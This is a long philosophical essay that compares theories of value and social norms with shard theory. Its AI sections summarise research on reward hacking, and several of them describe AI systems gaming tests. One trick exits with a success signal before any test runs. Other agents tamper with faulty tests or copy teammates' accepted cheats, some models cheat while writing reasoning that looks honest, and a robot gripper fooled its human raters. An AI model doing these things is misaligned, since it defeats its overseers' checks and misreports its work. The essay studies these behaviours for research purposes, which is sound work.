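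Taylor's view is compatible with people learning to make strong evaluations. Children learn arithmetic partly through praise, and their sums can still be right or wrong. A scientific account needn't leave out worth, either. *How words shape our world*, a review in Prospect, complains that Taylor underestimates naturalists, who hold that nature is all there is. A naturalist needn't believe that the natural sciences provide the only reliable way to understand the world. Shard theorists can therefore say that strong evaluations have causes and that people can have better or worse reasons for them, but they can't use the causes in place of the reasons. For example, learning that reward strengthened a man's self-control doesn't help him decide whether it is worth having.

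### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

It is almost impossible to change only how a person understands an action while keeping the action and its reward the same. Researchers can come closer with a language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They taught a model about several such tricks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked. In one trick, the program exits with a success signal before any test has checked its answer.

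The model learned to cheat, and it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a short instruction telling the model that this kind of cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Similarly, people can bluff at poker for years without becoming dishonest in the rest of their lives.

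Pope and Turner's mechanism offers an explanation, since it holds that reward strengthens whatever the learner was thinking when it acted. If a model thinks of its action as breaking the rules, reward may strengthen rule-breaking in general. This is less likely if the model thinks of the action as allowed.

There is also a less interesting explanation, on which the model needn't understand permission at all. Suppose the probability that it cheats is

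$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(g+c)}}$$

where *g* is a general tendency to cheat and *c* is the effect of the instruction. When cheating earns a reward, REINFORCE increases *g* in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the model starts out cheating 5 per cent of the time, each reward pushes *g* up by an amount proportional to 0.95. If the instruction has already raised the rate to 90 per cent, the push is proportional to only 0.1. Most of the cheating then depends on the instruction, and the general tendency hardly changes.

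A separate study of inoculation prompting on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives this explanation some support. It found that prompts that elicited a behaviour more strongly tended to inoculate against it better, though the correlation was noisy. In some cases, longer training weakened the effect. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could compare two instructions that make cheating equally likely, only one of which describes it as allowed.

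The result may also not hold for every model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's experiments with open models from two families. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was weaker and less consistent. When the models were told about the tricks and asked not to use them, the four most misaligned runs had overall misalignment rates of only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent. In three of those runs, a test of whether the model would frame a colleague contributed most to the rate. One reader noticed that the instruction "please hack" led to the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, although the error bars were wide.

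Golechha and colleagues also found something closer to self-interpretation. Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In some runs, training penalised the models for drifting too far from the original model, and they then more often cheated while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. Without the penalty, they reasoned openly about the trick and were more misaligned afterwards. The penalty restrains every kind of change, so it may have reduced the misalignment directly, and the result doesn't establish that cheating changes a model more when the model describes what it is doing as cheating. The researchers suggest that models which don't mention the trick may have memorised it more.

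A trainer's description isn't yet self-interpretation in Taylor's sense. The trainers decide what is allowed, so a model that accepts their instruction can't be wrong about what is allowed the way a vain man can be wrong about why he is dieting. The instruction also covers only what the model may do, not whether its motives are good. And the model didn't arrive at this description by finding that an earlier one didn't fit. The Anthropic experiment suggests that reward can have very different effects on a learner depending on how the rewarded action is framed. Shard theorists should expect this, but framing plays no part in their usual examples of juice and donuts.

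### Collecting values by interview

Some AI researchers have tried to build directly on Taylor. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend. Her need for a place that is open is merely instrumental, but her wish for somewhere intimate is a value because it reflects what she cares about in the friendship.

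To find out a person's values, the researchers ask what she pays attention to when she chooses, and keep only the items she regards as part of living well. In a talk of the same name, Klingefjord (2024) uses honesty as an example. One person notices how the words feel in his body as he says them. Another considers whether a listener might think she means something stronger than she does, and a third checks that he has rigorous evidence. The researchers treat these as three values, although all three people would call their value "honesty".

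A value of this kind looks a lot like a shard, because it belongs to a context and affects which options a person notices. But Klingefjord and colleagues would not count most cravings for donuts as values, while Pope and Turner do.

Klingefjord and colleagues' short definition of a value is broader than Taylor's. If a man chooses vanilla ice cream for its taste, his criterion fits the definition because it isn't merely instrumental, yet Meijer uses this choice as an example of weak evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues add that a value must involve something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", which excludes the ice cream and comes closer to what Taylor meant. But they record only what people attend to when they live up to a value, and not what those people would be ashamed of, so they lose the contrast between higher and lower that Taylor considered essential.

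The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a choice they had made or someone they admired. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a list of things they attend to, which the researchers call a values card.

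GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's, and the participants judged whether that person had become wiser. A wiser value was supposed to clarify what had mattered in the old one, or to balance it with something else that mattered. This survey question applies Taylor's comparative test. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links from less wise to wiser ones, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Many also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them.

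These are impressive figures for a process with a median length of 15 minutes, but they mostly measure satisfaction, and someone could be just as satisfied with a card that flattered her. The researchers' main safeguard is to ask about real choices, since it is harder to invent what you attended to when choosing than to repeat a slogan. They didn't follow participants to see whether they kept choosing by their cards when that meant giving something up. So we can't tell whether a given interview uncovered a value, helped to create one, or only produced a pleasing description. Taylor would expect a good interview to do some uncovering and some creating.

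Another weakness of the wisdom judgements is that participants were judging fictional people, in stories GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. It would help to know how many participants would have approved of the opposite change if GPT-4 had written an equally good story for it.

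In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and several colleagues argue that utility functions, preference rankings and unstructured text are poor at distinguishing people's values from other influences on them. They call for "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing preferences and help a system apply a value in an unfamiliar situation. Pope and Turner's definition doesn't distinguish values from other influences either, and measuring shards more accurately wouldn't help much, since a man's craving for donuts may be stronger and last longer than his self-respect. Klingefjord and colleagues addressed this problem by asking people which influences they honour. Shard theorists could do the same, but they would then rely on people's interpretations of themselves to find out which shards are values.

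## Can a value belong to a community if shards belong to individuals?

Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed people individually about their own values. Heidegger and Taylor thought that people hold some values together, so no single person's answers would contain them. Every shard, however, is in one person's brain. If a community's values are only the shards of many individuals, shard theorists need to explain how a person can get those values wrong.

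### What one does

Heidegger observed that we encounter other people through everyday objects. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we see a boat at anchor as an acquaintance's, or at least as somebody's. He argued that living with others is part of being a person at all, and that only a creature of this kind can be lonely.

He called these others *das Man*. Translators often write "the 'they'", which suggests a crowd of other people, but Heidegger meant the people from whom one mostly doesn't distinguish oneself. Dreyfus preferred "the one", as in what one does and doesn't do. His example of such a norm is how close people stand when they talk. The right distance seems to differ between societies, and it changes with the noise in the room and with whether the other person is a lover, a friend or a business acquaintance. Hardly anyone learns the distance in centimetres,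 but people know when someone has come too close.

On this reading, "the one" is a culture, and Heidegger denied that it is the sum of its members. The culture also shapes the roles people live for. A carpenter acts for the sake of being a carpenter, but what a good carpenter does depends on when and where he lives.

Critics complain that Heidegger passes over direct dealings between people. Frederick Olafson argued that Heidegger never explains why the uses of things must be common to everyone. One explanation would be that people learn these uses from each other, as when a child learns from her father what a spoon is for. Heidegger's defenders can answer that such learning is only a cause: it enables someone to live with others but isn't part of what living with others is. Gallagher and Jacobson, among others, doubt that learning matters so little. If they are right, shard theorists can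 contribute, because they study this kind of cause.

### Sawing, dancing and talking

Taylor's essay "To Follow a Rule" is about actions that belong to no single person. Rothfork's *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers* lists using a two-person saw, dancing and having a conversation among its examples. Each pull on the saw makes sense only as half of a stroke. A person can do such things alone only in a secondary way, as when she talks to herself by taking both parts in turn. Taylor concludes that much of what people do depends on each person understanding herself as "integrally part of a 'we'".

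Taylor also warns against the common mistake of noticing a pattern in what people do, writing it down as a rule, and then treating the rule as the cause of the behaviour. But a man can defer to an elder without having the word "deference", let alone a rule about it. Taylor compares a written rule to a map, which shows a whole route at once, whereas the traveller follows it over time and has to judge what each stretch requires.

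Talk of a "we" may suggest a group mind, and *Entre Nous* asks whether Taylor is committed to one. He holds that when people attend to something together, it is irreducibly "for us" and not merely for me and for you. The article considers two readings of this common space, one in which a new social layer emerges and another in which conversation extends the minds of the people in it.

Shard theorists can partly accommodate Taylor's view without either. The juice shard depends on the child's concept of juice, and a shard for sawing could likewise depend on the concept of sawing together. Each sawyer's world model would then include a "we". But someone can be wrong about whether there is a "we". Suppose a man on a bench chats for a minute to a neighbour who is talking into an earpiece. The man's shards may be just as they would be in a conversation, even though he isn't having one.

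### What makes something a mistake

Rouse's *Practice Theory* (2007) traces the main argument for common norms to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that someone can always interpret a rule in a deviant way. If we add a second rule for interpreting the first, a person can interpret that one in a deviant way too, and so on. Wittgenstein concluded that people must have a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation and that shows in what they do. Many social theorists call this a practice.

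Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982 with an example from arithmetic. Define a strange kind of addition by

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a girl has never added a number as large as 57, her past sums fit both + and ⊕, a function that gives the same results as + when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her disposition to say 125 doesn't explain why 125, and not 5, is her correct answer to 68 + 57, because she could also be disposed to give a wrong answer. If she regularly forgets to carry, for example, she is disposed to say 115.

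The first half of this puzzle resembles Dreyfus's problem of similarity, because the same history of rewards fits more than one way of generalising to new cases. The second half would remain even if neuroscientists discovered exactly how each person generalises. Suppose a man moves abroad and stands 50 centimetres from his new colleagues, who are used to 80. He is too close, yet his shards are working just as past reward trained them to, and none bids against where he is standing. The reward he loses when people edge away doesn't explain why he is mistaken, because he would still be too close if his colleagues were too polite to move, and a successful lie can earn plenty of reward.

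Haugeland (1982) makes the same contrast with tools in *Heidegger on Being a Person*. An ape that uses a stick to get bananas may succeed or fail, but it can't misuse the stick. A person who carves graffiti with a screwdriver is misusing it, however well the carving turns out, because that isn't what screwdrivers are for.

Haugeland thought that norms of this kind could arise among creatures without language or reason, provided they were conformists, meaning that they imitate one another and censure neighbours who act differently. He compared this to the way animals that merely like company gather into distinct herds, which can outlast their current members. Conformists' habits likewise gather into clusters, which newcomers learn and pass on.

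Haugeland gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Let *x*ᵢ be the distance at which person *i* stands and *x̄* the group's average, and suppose that pressure from the others moves each person part of the way towards it:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

If four people start at 40, 60, 80 and 100 centimetres and *α* is 0.5, one round brings them to 55, 65, 75 and 85. After five rounds, their distances differ by less than 2 centimetres, and the average is still 70, which nobody chose. In a large group, each newcomer would barely shift the average, so the distance could persist long after the original members had died.

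Imitation alone could produce this convergence. Haugeland adds censure because without it the person at 40 centimetres would only be unusual. Once the others object, he is doing something one isn't supposed to do. In a conforming group, each habit of acting comes with a second habit of censuring people who don't act that way, and a person can also censure herself.

Communities also censure whole persons. Haugeland imagines conformists that are beehives instead of people. If stinging any one bee makes the entire hive stop visiting a forbidden flower, the others hold the hive to account. Similarly, if a man's craving leads him to steal a donut, his neighbours blame him, and it would be odd to blame his donut shard.

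Shard theorists can accept nearly all of this, because Haugeland builds norms entirely out of individual dispositions that people strengthen or weaken in one another. The account works well for standing distance, where the only standard seems to be what the group will tolerate. It works badly for sums, because it implies that 115 would become the correct answer if everyone forgot to carry and frowned at those who remembered.

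### Similar habits, separately acquired

The philosopher Stephen Turner (not the shard theorist) denies that people have practices in common. He argued this in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) and restated the argument in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013). He thinks that for people to share a practice, they must have the same thing in their heads. The usual reason for believing they do is that they couldn't understand one another without a common framework. Turner replies that mutual understanding shows at most that each person relies on something unspoken, which could differ from person to person.

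He then asks how the same tacit thing could get into many people's heads. Even explicit communication is prone to error, and a learner has to pick up anything tacit through training and experience, which are less reliable still. A process that gave everyone an exact copy would be "little short of magical". Real training leads people to perform similarly, but their inner workings can still differ. On his view, public ritual is a technique for producing similar habits, not an expression of a common framework. Prayer, for example, affects different worshippers differently.

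People can also come to act alike because they handle the same things. When American Indians took up riding, they may have learned little or nothing from European horsemanship. The horse itself made new ways of hunting, fighting and living possible, and each rider had to adapt to it.

Shard theorists could adopt this argument almost unchanged. In *Brains/Practices/Relativism*, Stephen Turner (2002) bases a version of it on neural networks, in which learning produces patterns of response unique to each individual. He concludes that there is no common "server" from which people download a culture. Suppose two children have each learned to share their toys through years of praise. One may have learned to enjoy a grateful face and the other to avoid a row. Their sharing would look the same at a birthday party, but they might behave very differently with a child too shy to show gratitude or make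 a fuss.

He also answers the argument from correctness. In *Practice Relativism* (2007), he argues that we can explain everything we need to without treating practices as normative. When the newcomer stands too close, his colleagues wince, someone drops a hint, and he moves back. Each of these events has causes in somebody's habits, and we can predict all of them without adding that the newcomer was really in the wrong.

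Rouse and the philosopher Theodore Schatzki reply that a practice was never meant to be a hidden cause. Rouse holds that practices are inherently normative because they divide actions into correct and incorrect ones. Schatzki says people in a practice need only coordinate, which doesn't require complete sameness. He borrows Taylor's phrase that norms are "out there in the practices themselves".

Two people using a saw need habits that fit together, but the habits don't have to be identical, since one person pulls while the other gives way. The same is true of many dances, in which one partner leads and the other follows. The demand for sameness therefore misses Taylor's point. Stephen Turner's argument is stronger when it concerns explanation, because a scientist can predict the wince without the concept of a mistake. But a teacher needs that concept to mark 115 wrong, because she isn't predicting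 what other people would write.

The earlier test compares a community with scattered hermits who have acquired the same habits by chance. Shard theorists can explain much of the difference. People in the community reward and discourage one another, so changing one member's habits will gradually change the others', while a change in one hermit affects nobody else. But suppose each hermit also happens to wince when someone stands 50 centimetres away. If we describe only shards, the hermit who winces at his first visitor is exactly like the colleague who winces at the newcomer. Haugeland could say that the newcomer has broken a norm and the hermit's visitor hasn't.

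### Does the feedback have to come from equals?

Pope and Alex Turner admit that their main post leaves out cultural learning. In a 2022 comment, a critic said they thought people grow up cooperative because they live in a society whose feedback they have to follow, and that the same process might fail with a being much more powerful than those around it. Someone replied that the imbalance of power would favour the human trainers, since total control of another agent's reward circuits is a huge advantage.

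Alex Turner answered that power differences play no part in the mechanism. Other people's feedback makes someone more considerate by causing reinforcement events in her brain, and it doesn't matter whether an equal caused them. AI researchers therefore need to supply good reinforcement events.

The critic then raised the problem that if an agent fools people into approving of what it did, their approval strengthens whatever led to the trick. For example, a robot gripper learned to place its hand in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object. The critic suspected that this is a smaller problem among humans because they can't reliably deceive one another. Alex Turner pointed out that if shard theory is true, human-compatible values have only ever come from processes of this general kind, so anyone who argues that such processes are flawed has to explain why they worked on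 people.

He is right that feedback can change a person only by changing her brain. But the critic's point about deception suggests that equality affects which events occur. A friend as clever as you will often notice when your help is only for show, and will withhold her thanks.

Alex Turner's answer also makes the community replaceable. Suppose a girl is raised by machines that smile and frown exactly when loving parents would. If only reinforcement events matter, she should become as considerate as a girl from an ordinary family, and perhaps she would. But when she says "please", she isn't joining in a custom, because nobody around her has one. An engineer may reasonably not care about that, but on Heidegger's account she would be missing something that every ordinary child has.

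### A theory that starts from approval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start with the community. Haugeland contrasts the person as a reasoning, word-using creature with the person as a participant in a community, and they build on the second view. Their central question is how people live together. In their view, ways of settling conflict hold a society together while its members go on wanting different things. They reject the idea that a society works because of an underlying agreement on some objective.

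They define a norm in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Some conventions have a narrow scope, such as two friends taking turns to pay for dinner, and others have a wide scope, covering a large group of strangers. A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning with wide scope encourages it or discourages its opposite.

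So 80 centimetres is the norm in the newcomer's office because people in that society customarily react badly to strangers who come closer, not merely because most people there stand that far apart. Leibo and colleagues also use standing distance as an example. They call it an implicit norm, one that people can't put into standard words although they agree about particular cases.

By this definition, the newcomer's mistake depends on how a whole population tends to react, so no scan of his brain would reveal it. Leibo and colleagues add that individuals acting alone can't change what is appropriate among strangers, though people acting together can. In that sense, a value can belong to a community even though each disapproving reaction belongs to an individual. Stephen Turner's objection has little force here, since people can disapprove of the same thing for quite different inner reasons.

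The theory also includes a model of the individual, in which the brain works somewhat like a language model. It predicts what would plausibly come next, given what has happened so far, and the person acts accordingly. Someone who walks into a funeral lowers her voice because that is what she predicts a person would do there. This model explains cultural learning, which the juice story does not, because a child can absorb such patterns from other people's talk and behaviour before anyone rewards her for following them. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that brains contain language models. They follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in judging a theory by its usefulness.

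Shard theorists would recognise several of the facts this model is meant to explain, including that appropriate behaviour depends on context and is often automatic. Leibo and colleagues add that norms are often arbitrary and change over time. Like Haugeland's account, theirs does not guarantee that a norm is good, and they acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. When they discuss AI, they distinguish sanctioning in one direction from sanctioning in both, a difference that is lost if only the resulting reinforcement events are considered. Shorter follow-up papers, continuing into 2026, apply the theory to human behaviour and to questions about AI such as personhood.

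### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

If norms are patterns of approval, groups of AI agents might form them too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so every correct program failed a test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

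Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33 per cent cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced this increase to one sentence telling the agents that code which passes is accepted. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

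Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an "accepted" label acts as permission, much as people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval. Agents were far more likely to copy the same cheat when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The second explanation is that the cheat gives agents a method that passes, when honest code always failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

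Neither explanation requires a norm in Haugeland's sense or in that of Leibo and colleagues, because the approval came from an automatic check and not from other agents. Approval from a teammate seems to have had no effect, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when a cheating agent praised the cheat in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

Disapproval worked better. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. This looks like the effect of censure, but the warning named the faulty test as well as the rule, and that information may also have reduced cheating. With another model, gpt-4.1, a note acknowledging that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent without any teammate objecting. Vaid could separate the two effects by having a teammate object to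 the cheat without mentioning the fault. Agents outside these experiments have also objected to cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which cheating spread and some agents reported it.

Haugeland's norms also outlast the individuals who keep them, but there is little evidence of this among the agents. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents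 with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. But on the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This suggests that the agents were mainly passing on a solution, and that their more general readiness to cheat lasted about as long as the conversation.

The experiments involved no reinforcement events, and the models' weights never changed, which is awkward for an account that makes everything depend on reinforcement. Shard theorists would have to say that the record altered each agent's context, which activated tendencies left by earlier training. This is consistent with their theory and would help explain why models reacted so differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that such rankings may depend on the setting, since another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied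 cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

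## Can a shard have the structure of a practice?

Shard theorists usually describe shards for things a person wants to get, such as juice or a friend's company. Peli Grietzer, who also worked on the maze study, thinks there could also be shards in which the way a person pursues something is part of what she values. He was inspired by the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice.

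### Chess for candy

In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. While candy is her only reason to play, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes she will eventually find new reasons to play in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands, after which she would defeat only herself by cheating.

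Candy is an external good in chess, because the child could get it in other ways. Money and fame are external goods too, and the more one person has, the less there usually is for others. The satisfaction of a well-judged attack is an internal good. We can describe it only in terms of chess or a similar game, and only people who have played can recognise it. When someone achieves such a good, others who take part in the practice gain as well. For example, W. G. Grace's new way of batting enriched everyone who cared about cricket.

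For MacIntyre, a practice is a complex, cooperative and socially established activity in which people achieve internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence. This extends both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess, farming, physics and family life are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not.

Taking part in a practice differs from skilled coping. Someone who changes gear without thinking copes skilfully, but MacIntyre insists that a practice is "never just a set of technical skills". A beginner who agonises over every move at a chess club is taking part in a practice, although she doesn't yet cope skilfully. She has to accept that her play falls short of standards she didn't set, and that other players are better judges of it than she is. Dreyfus was ready to call the chopping tennis player an expert, but by MacIntyre's standard that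 player is ignoring the best that tennis players have achieved so far.

MacIntyre also denies that a practice has a goal fixed for all time. Medieval painters of saints made icons, and nobody asked whether the face looked like St Peter's. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters aimed at a likeness, and Rembrandt found a way to make a likeness serve as an icon. Each generation learned from earlier painters and changed what counted as a good portrait. MacIntyre argues that people can do this only if enough of them have certain virtues: honesty about their own failings, fairness in judging other people's work and the courage to risk their reputations.

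In MacIntyre's candy story, as in Pope and Turner's juice story, a child is rewarded with sugar and ends up valuing something besides the reward. MacIntyre doesn't explain how this happens, but shard theorists can. The candy strengthens the kind of thinking the child is doing when she wins, whether she is planning a clever attack or working out how to move a piece while nobody is looking. The mechanism therefore explains honest play and cheating equally well, whereas MacIntyre wants to say that the cheat is missing what chess has to offer.

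### Promoting honesty honestly

In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer (2023) proposed values of the form "promote x x-ingly", such as promoting peace peacefully or science scientifically. He was looking for a safe way for an AI to value traits such as transparency. An AI that tried to maximise its transparency over its lifetime might deceive people now to stop them from ever making it less transparent. If it were given a rule such as "never lie" instead, a capable AI may find ways around it.

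Grietzer describes his alternative as a shard that adds two scores. In symbols,

$$U(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big)$$

Here *x(a)* is a rating of how honest (or peaceful, or scientific) the action *a* is, and *X* is the total honesty of the agent's later actions. Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. The formula only describes how the shard behaves, and Grietzer doesn't suppose that the shard contains it or calculates anything.

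The following example is the writer's own, and its numbers are invented. An employee's boss asks about a failing project. The honesty of her answer can add at most 10 points, and her later honesty can add at most 3. She could tell the boss everything now. She could leave out one embarrassing detail for now and set up weekly meetings that will make it easier to report problems. Or she could lie, win a promotion, and spend years publishing full and truthful reports in her new job.

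| | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total with caps | Total without caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everything | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Omit a detail and arrange meetings | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Lie and win the promotion | 1 | 50 | 4 | 51 |

Without the caps she lies, but with them she omits the detail and arranges the meetings. Later honesty can add at most 3 points, so she will never give up more than 3 points of honesty now, however much she could gain later.

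### Why good mathematics leads to more of it

Grietzer thinks a shard of this kind can become powerful only if the trait *x* promotes itself. For honesty, this means that a more honest action now usually leads to more honesty later. He gives three requirements.

1. Reward for some honest actions must make the agent more honest in new situations. This is Dreyfus's problem of similarity, which Grietzer treats as a condition on *x*. He doesn't offer a general solution.

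2. Acting on the trait must produce the resources that the trait needs. Someone who dreams of great acting could become president of the United States and then have her pick of directors. She could also start in a regional theatre, act well, and get invited to work with better and better directors. The trait can sustain itself only if something like the regional route usually works.

3. The shard must keep developing in competition with other shards, or it will degenerate. Grietzer believes this follows if the trait meets the other two requirements.

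His main example of such a trait comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 qualities that people might mean by "good mathematics", including rigour, beauty, usefulness and good teaching. Tao points out that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others. In the 1970s Endre Szemerédi proved that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. One step in his proof was a lemma about very large networks, which other mathematicians later used in many unexpected ways. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof, and its methods led to many further theorems.

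Grietzer takes this to show that what counts as excellent mathematics depends partly on whether it builds on earlier excellent work and tends to bring about more. He infers that the most excellent mathematical actions are normally also roughly the best ones for the future of mathematics. He admits there are exceptions. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie do some long division by hand, long division would become the best thing Lurie could do for mathematics, but it still wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

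In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) agrees that the goals of mathematics have usually advanced together, but thinks they may stop doing so if people and machines pursue one or two of them too hard. An AI can produce a correct proof that nobody understands, not even the person who asked for it. It can also polish a proof until it is easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes on a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. If the difficulty helped, a smoother version of the paper might have led to less good mathematics later. Whether a trait promotes itself therefore depends on who is practising it and under what conditions, and mathematics could pass Grietzer's test for people but fail it for machines.

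### From shards to virtues

Grietzer extended his argument in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), where he argues that rational people fit their actions to practices rather than direct them at final goals. He describes practices as networks of actions, habits, standards and resources in which good actions reliably lead to more good actions. A mathematician wants to prove the theorem she is working on, but on Grietzer's account we can't neatly divide what she values into an end and the means to it.

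Grietzer thinks this changes how people should reflect on their values. Suppose someone values freedom and then learns that free people tend to be healthier and more comfortable. A typical consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will suspect that freedom matters only as a means to health and comfort. Grietzer would take the discovery as a reason to value freedom for its own sake, because it shows that freedom belongs to a group of goods that support one another. People often argue this way. Someone who defends quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible rarely means that it is worthwhile only for the technology.

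On this account, moral virtues are practices too. Unlike mathematics, kindness has no domain of its own, because a person can do almost anything kindly or unkindly. But a kind person cares about being kind in future and tries to ensure this only by kind means. Grietzer claims that very kind ways of promoting kindness are almost always available. He applies the 2023 formula to such virtues, and in both texts he suggests a possible third score for how honest or kind everyone else will be.

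He also thinks that practices last longer than goals. A government might set up a secret police force to kill opponents of democracy, and increase its funding whenever it reports finding one. The force then has an incentive to keep finding opponents, and may distort the government it was meant to protect. A government that promotes democracy by democratic methods strengthens only democratic habits. Shard theorists should find this plausible, since they hold that reward strengthens whatever led to it. But the argument works only if democratic methods succeed often enough to be rewarded.

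### Is the formula circular?

A commenter on the 2023 post called "promote x x-ingly" meaningless or tautological and asked for a formal definition. Grietzer replied by repeating the two-score formula. The formula itself isn't circular, because it takes the rating *x(a)* as given. For example, replacing honesty with loudness gives a clear instruction to promote loudness loudly.

The charge is more serious against the 2026 essay, where Grietzer says that excellent work is excellent partly because it leads to more excellent work. He compares this to health. A healthy tiger tends to still be a healthy tiger five minutes later, and the same is true of a healthy human. Both statements tell us something essential about health, but neither fully defines it, since we can tell a healthy tiger from a healthy human.

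In a note he suggests a model that shows why the circle need not be vicious. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, makes a page's importance depend on the importance of the pages that link to it, and still gives every page a definite score. A simple version for two fields of mathematics (not Grietzer's own) might be

$$s_A = 4 + 0.5\,s_B, \qquad s_B = 2 + 0.5\,s_A$$

The 4 and the 2 stand for merits that we can recognise separately, such as clear and surprising proofs, and the other terms stand for the credit each field gets for what it contributes to the other. The only solution is about 6.7 for field A and 5.3 for field B. If we replace the 4 and the 2 with zeros, both scores become zero. So excellence can depend partly on further excellence, if something else is worth having to begin with. Grietzer doubts that a model like this is a complete account.

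Self-promotion also doesn't distinguish good practices from bad ones. In a feud, each act of revenge makes further revenge more likely, so a family can promote revenge vengefully for generations. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves. He could add that revenge has few separate merits to start from, but then we would be ruling out the feud by our judgement of those merits rather than by the structure of the practice.

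### Prices and boundaries

Grietzer argues that defending practices with a utility function concedes little, because any behaviour fits some utility function. He also specifies that he is rejecting the consequentialist agent, which he defines as one whose valuation of a whole course of events barely changes if we alter only whether the agent performed a certain action. The employee does not fit this definition, because her score falls by 8 points out of a possible 13 if we replace her full answer with the lie and keep everything later the same.

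This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has brought back the maximising picture. However, the formula still weighs lying against other options. Suppose the employee's situation is so difficult that her most honest option scores only 3 and does nothing for her later honesty. The lie, which scores 4, then wins. MacIntyre considers cheating for the sake of chess self-defeating, rather than just a low-scoring option, because cheating can't achieve the goods of chess.

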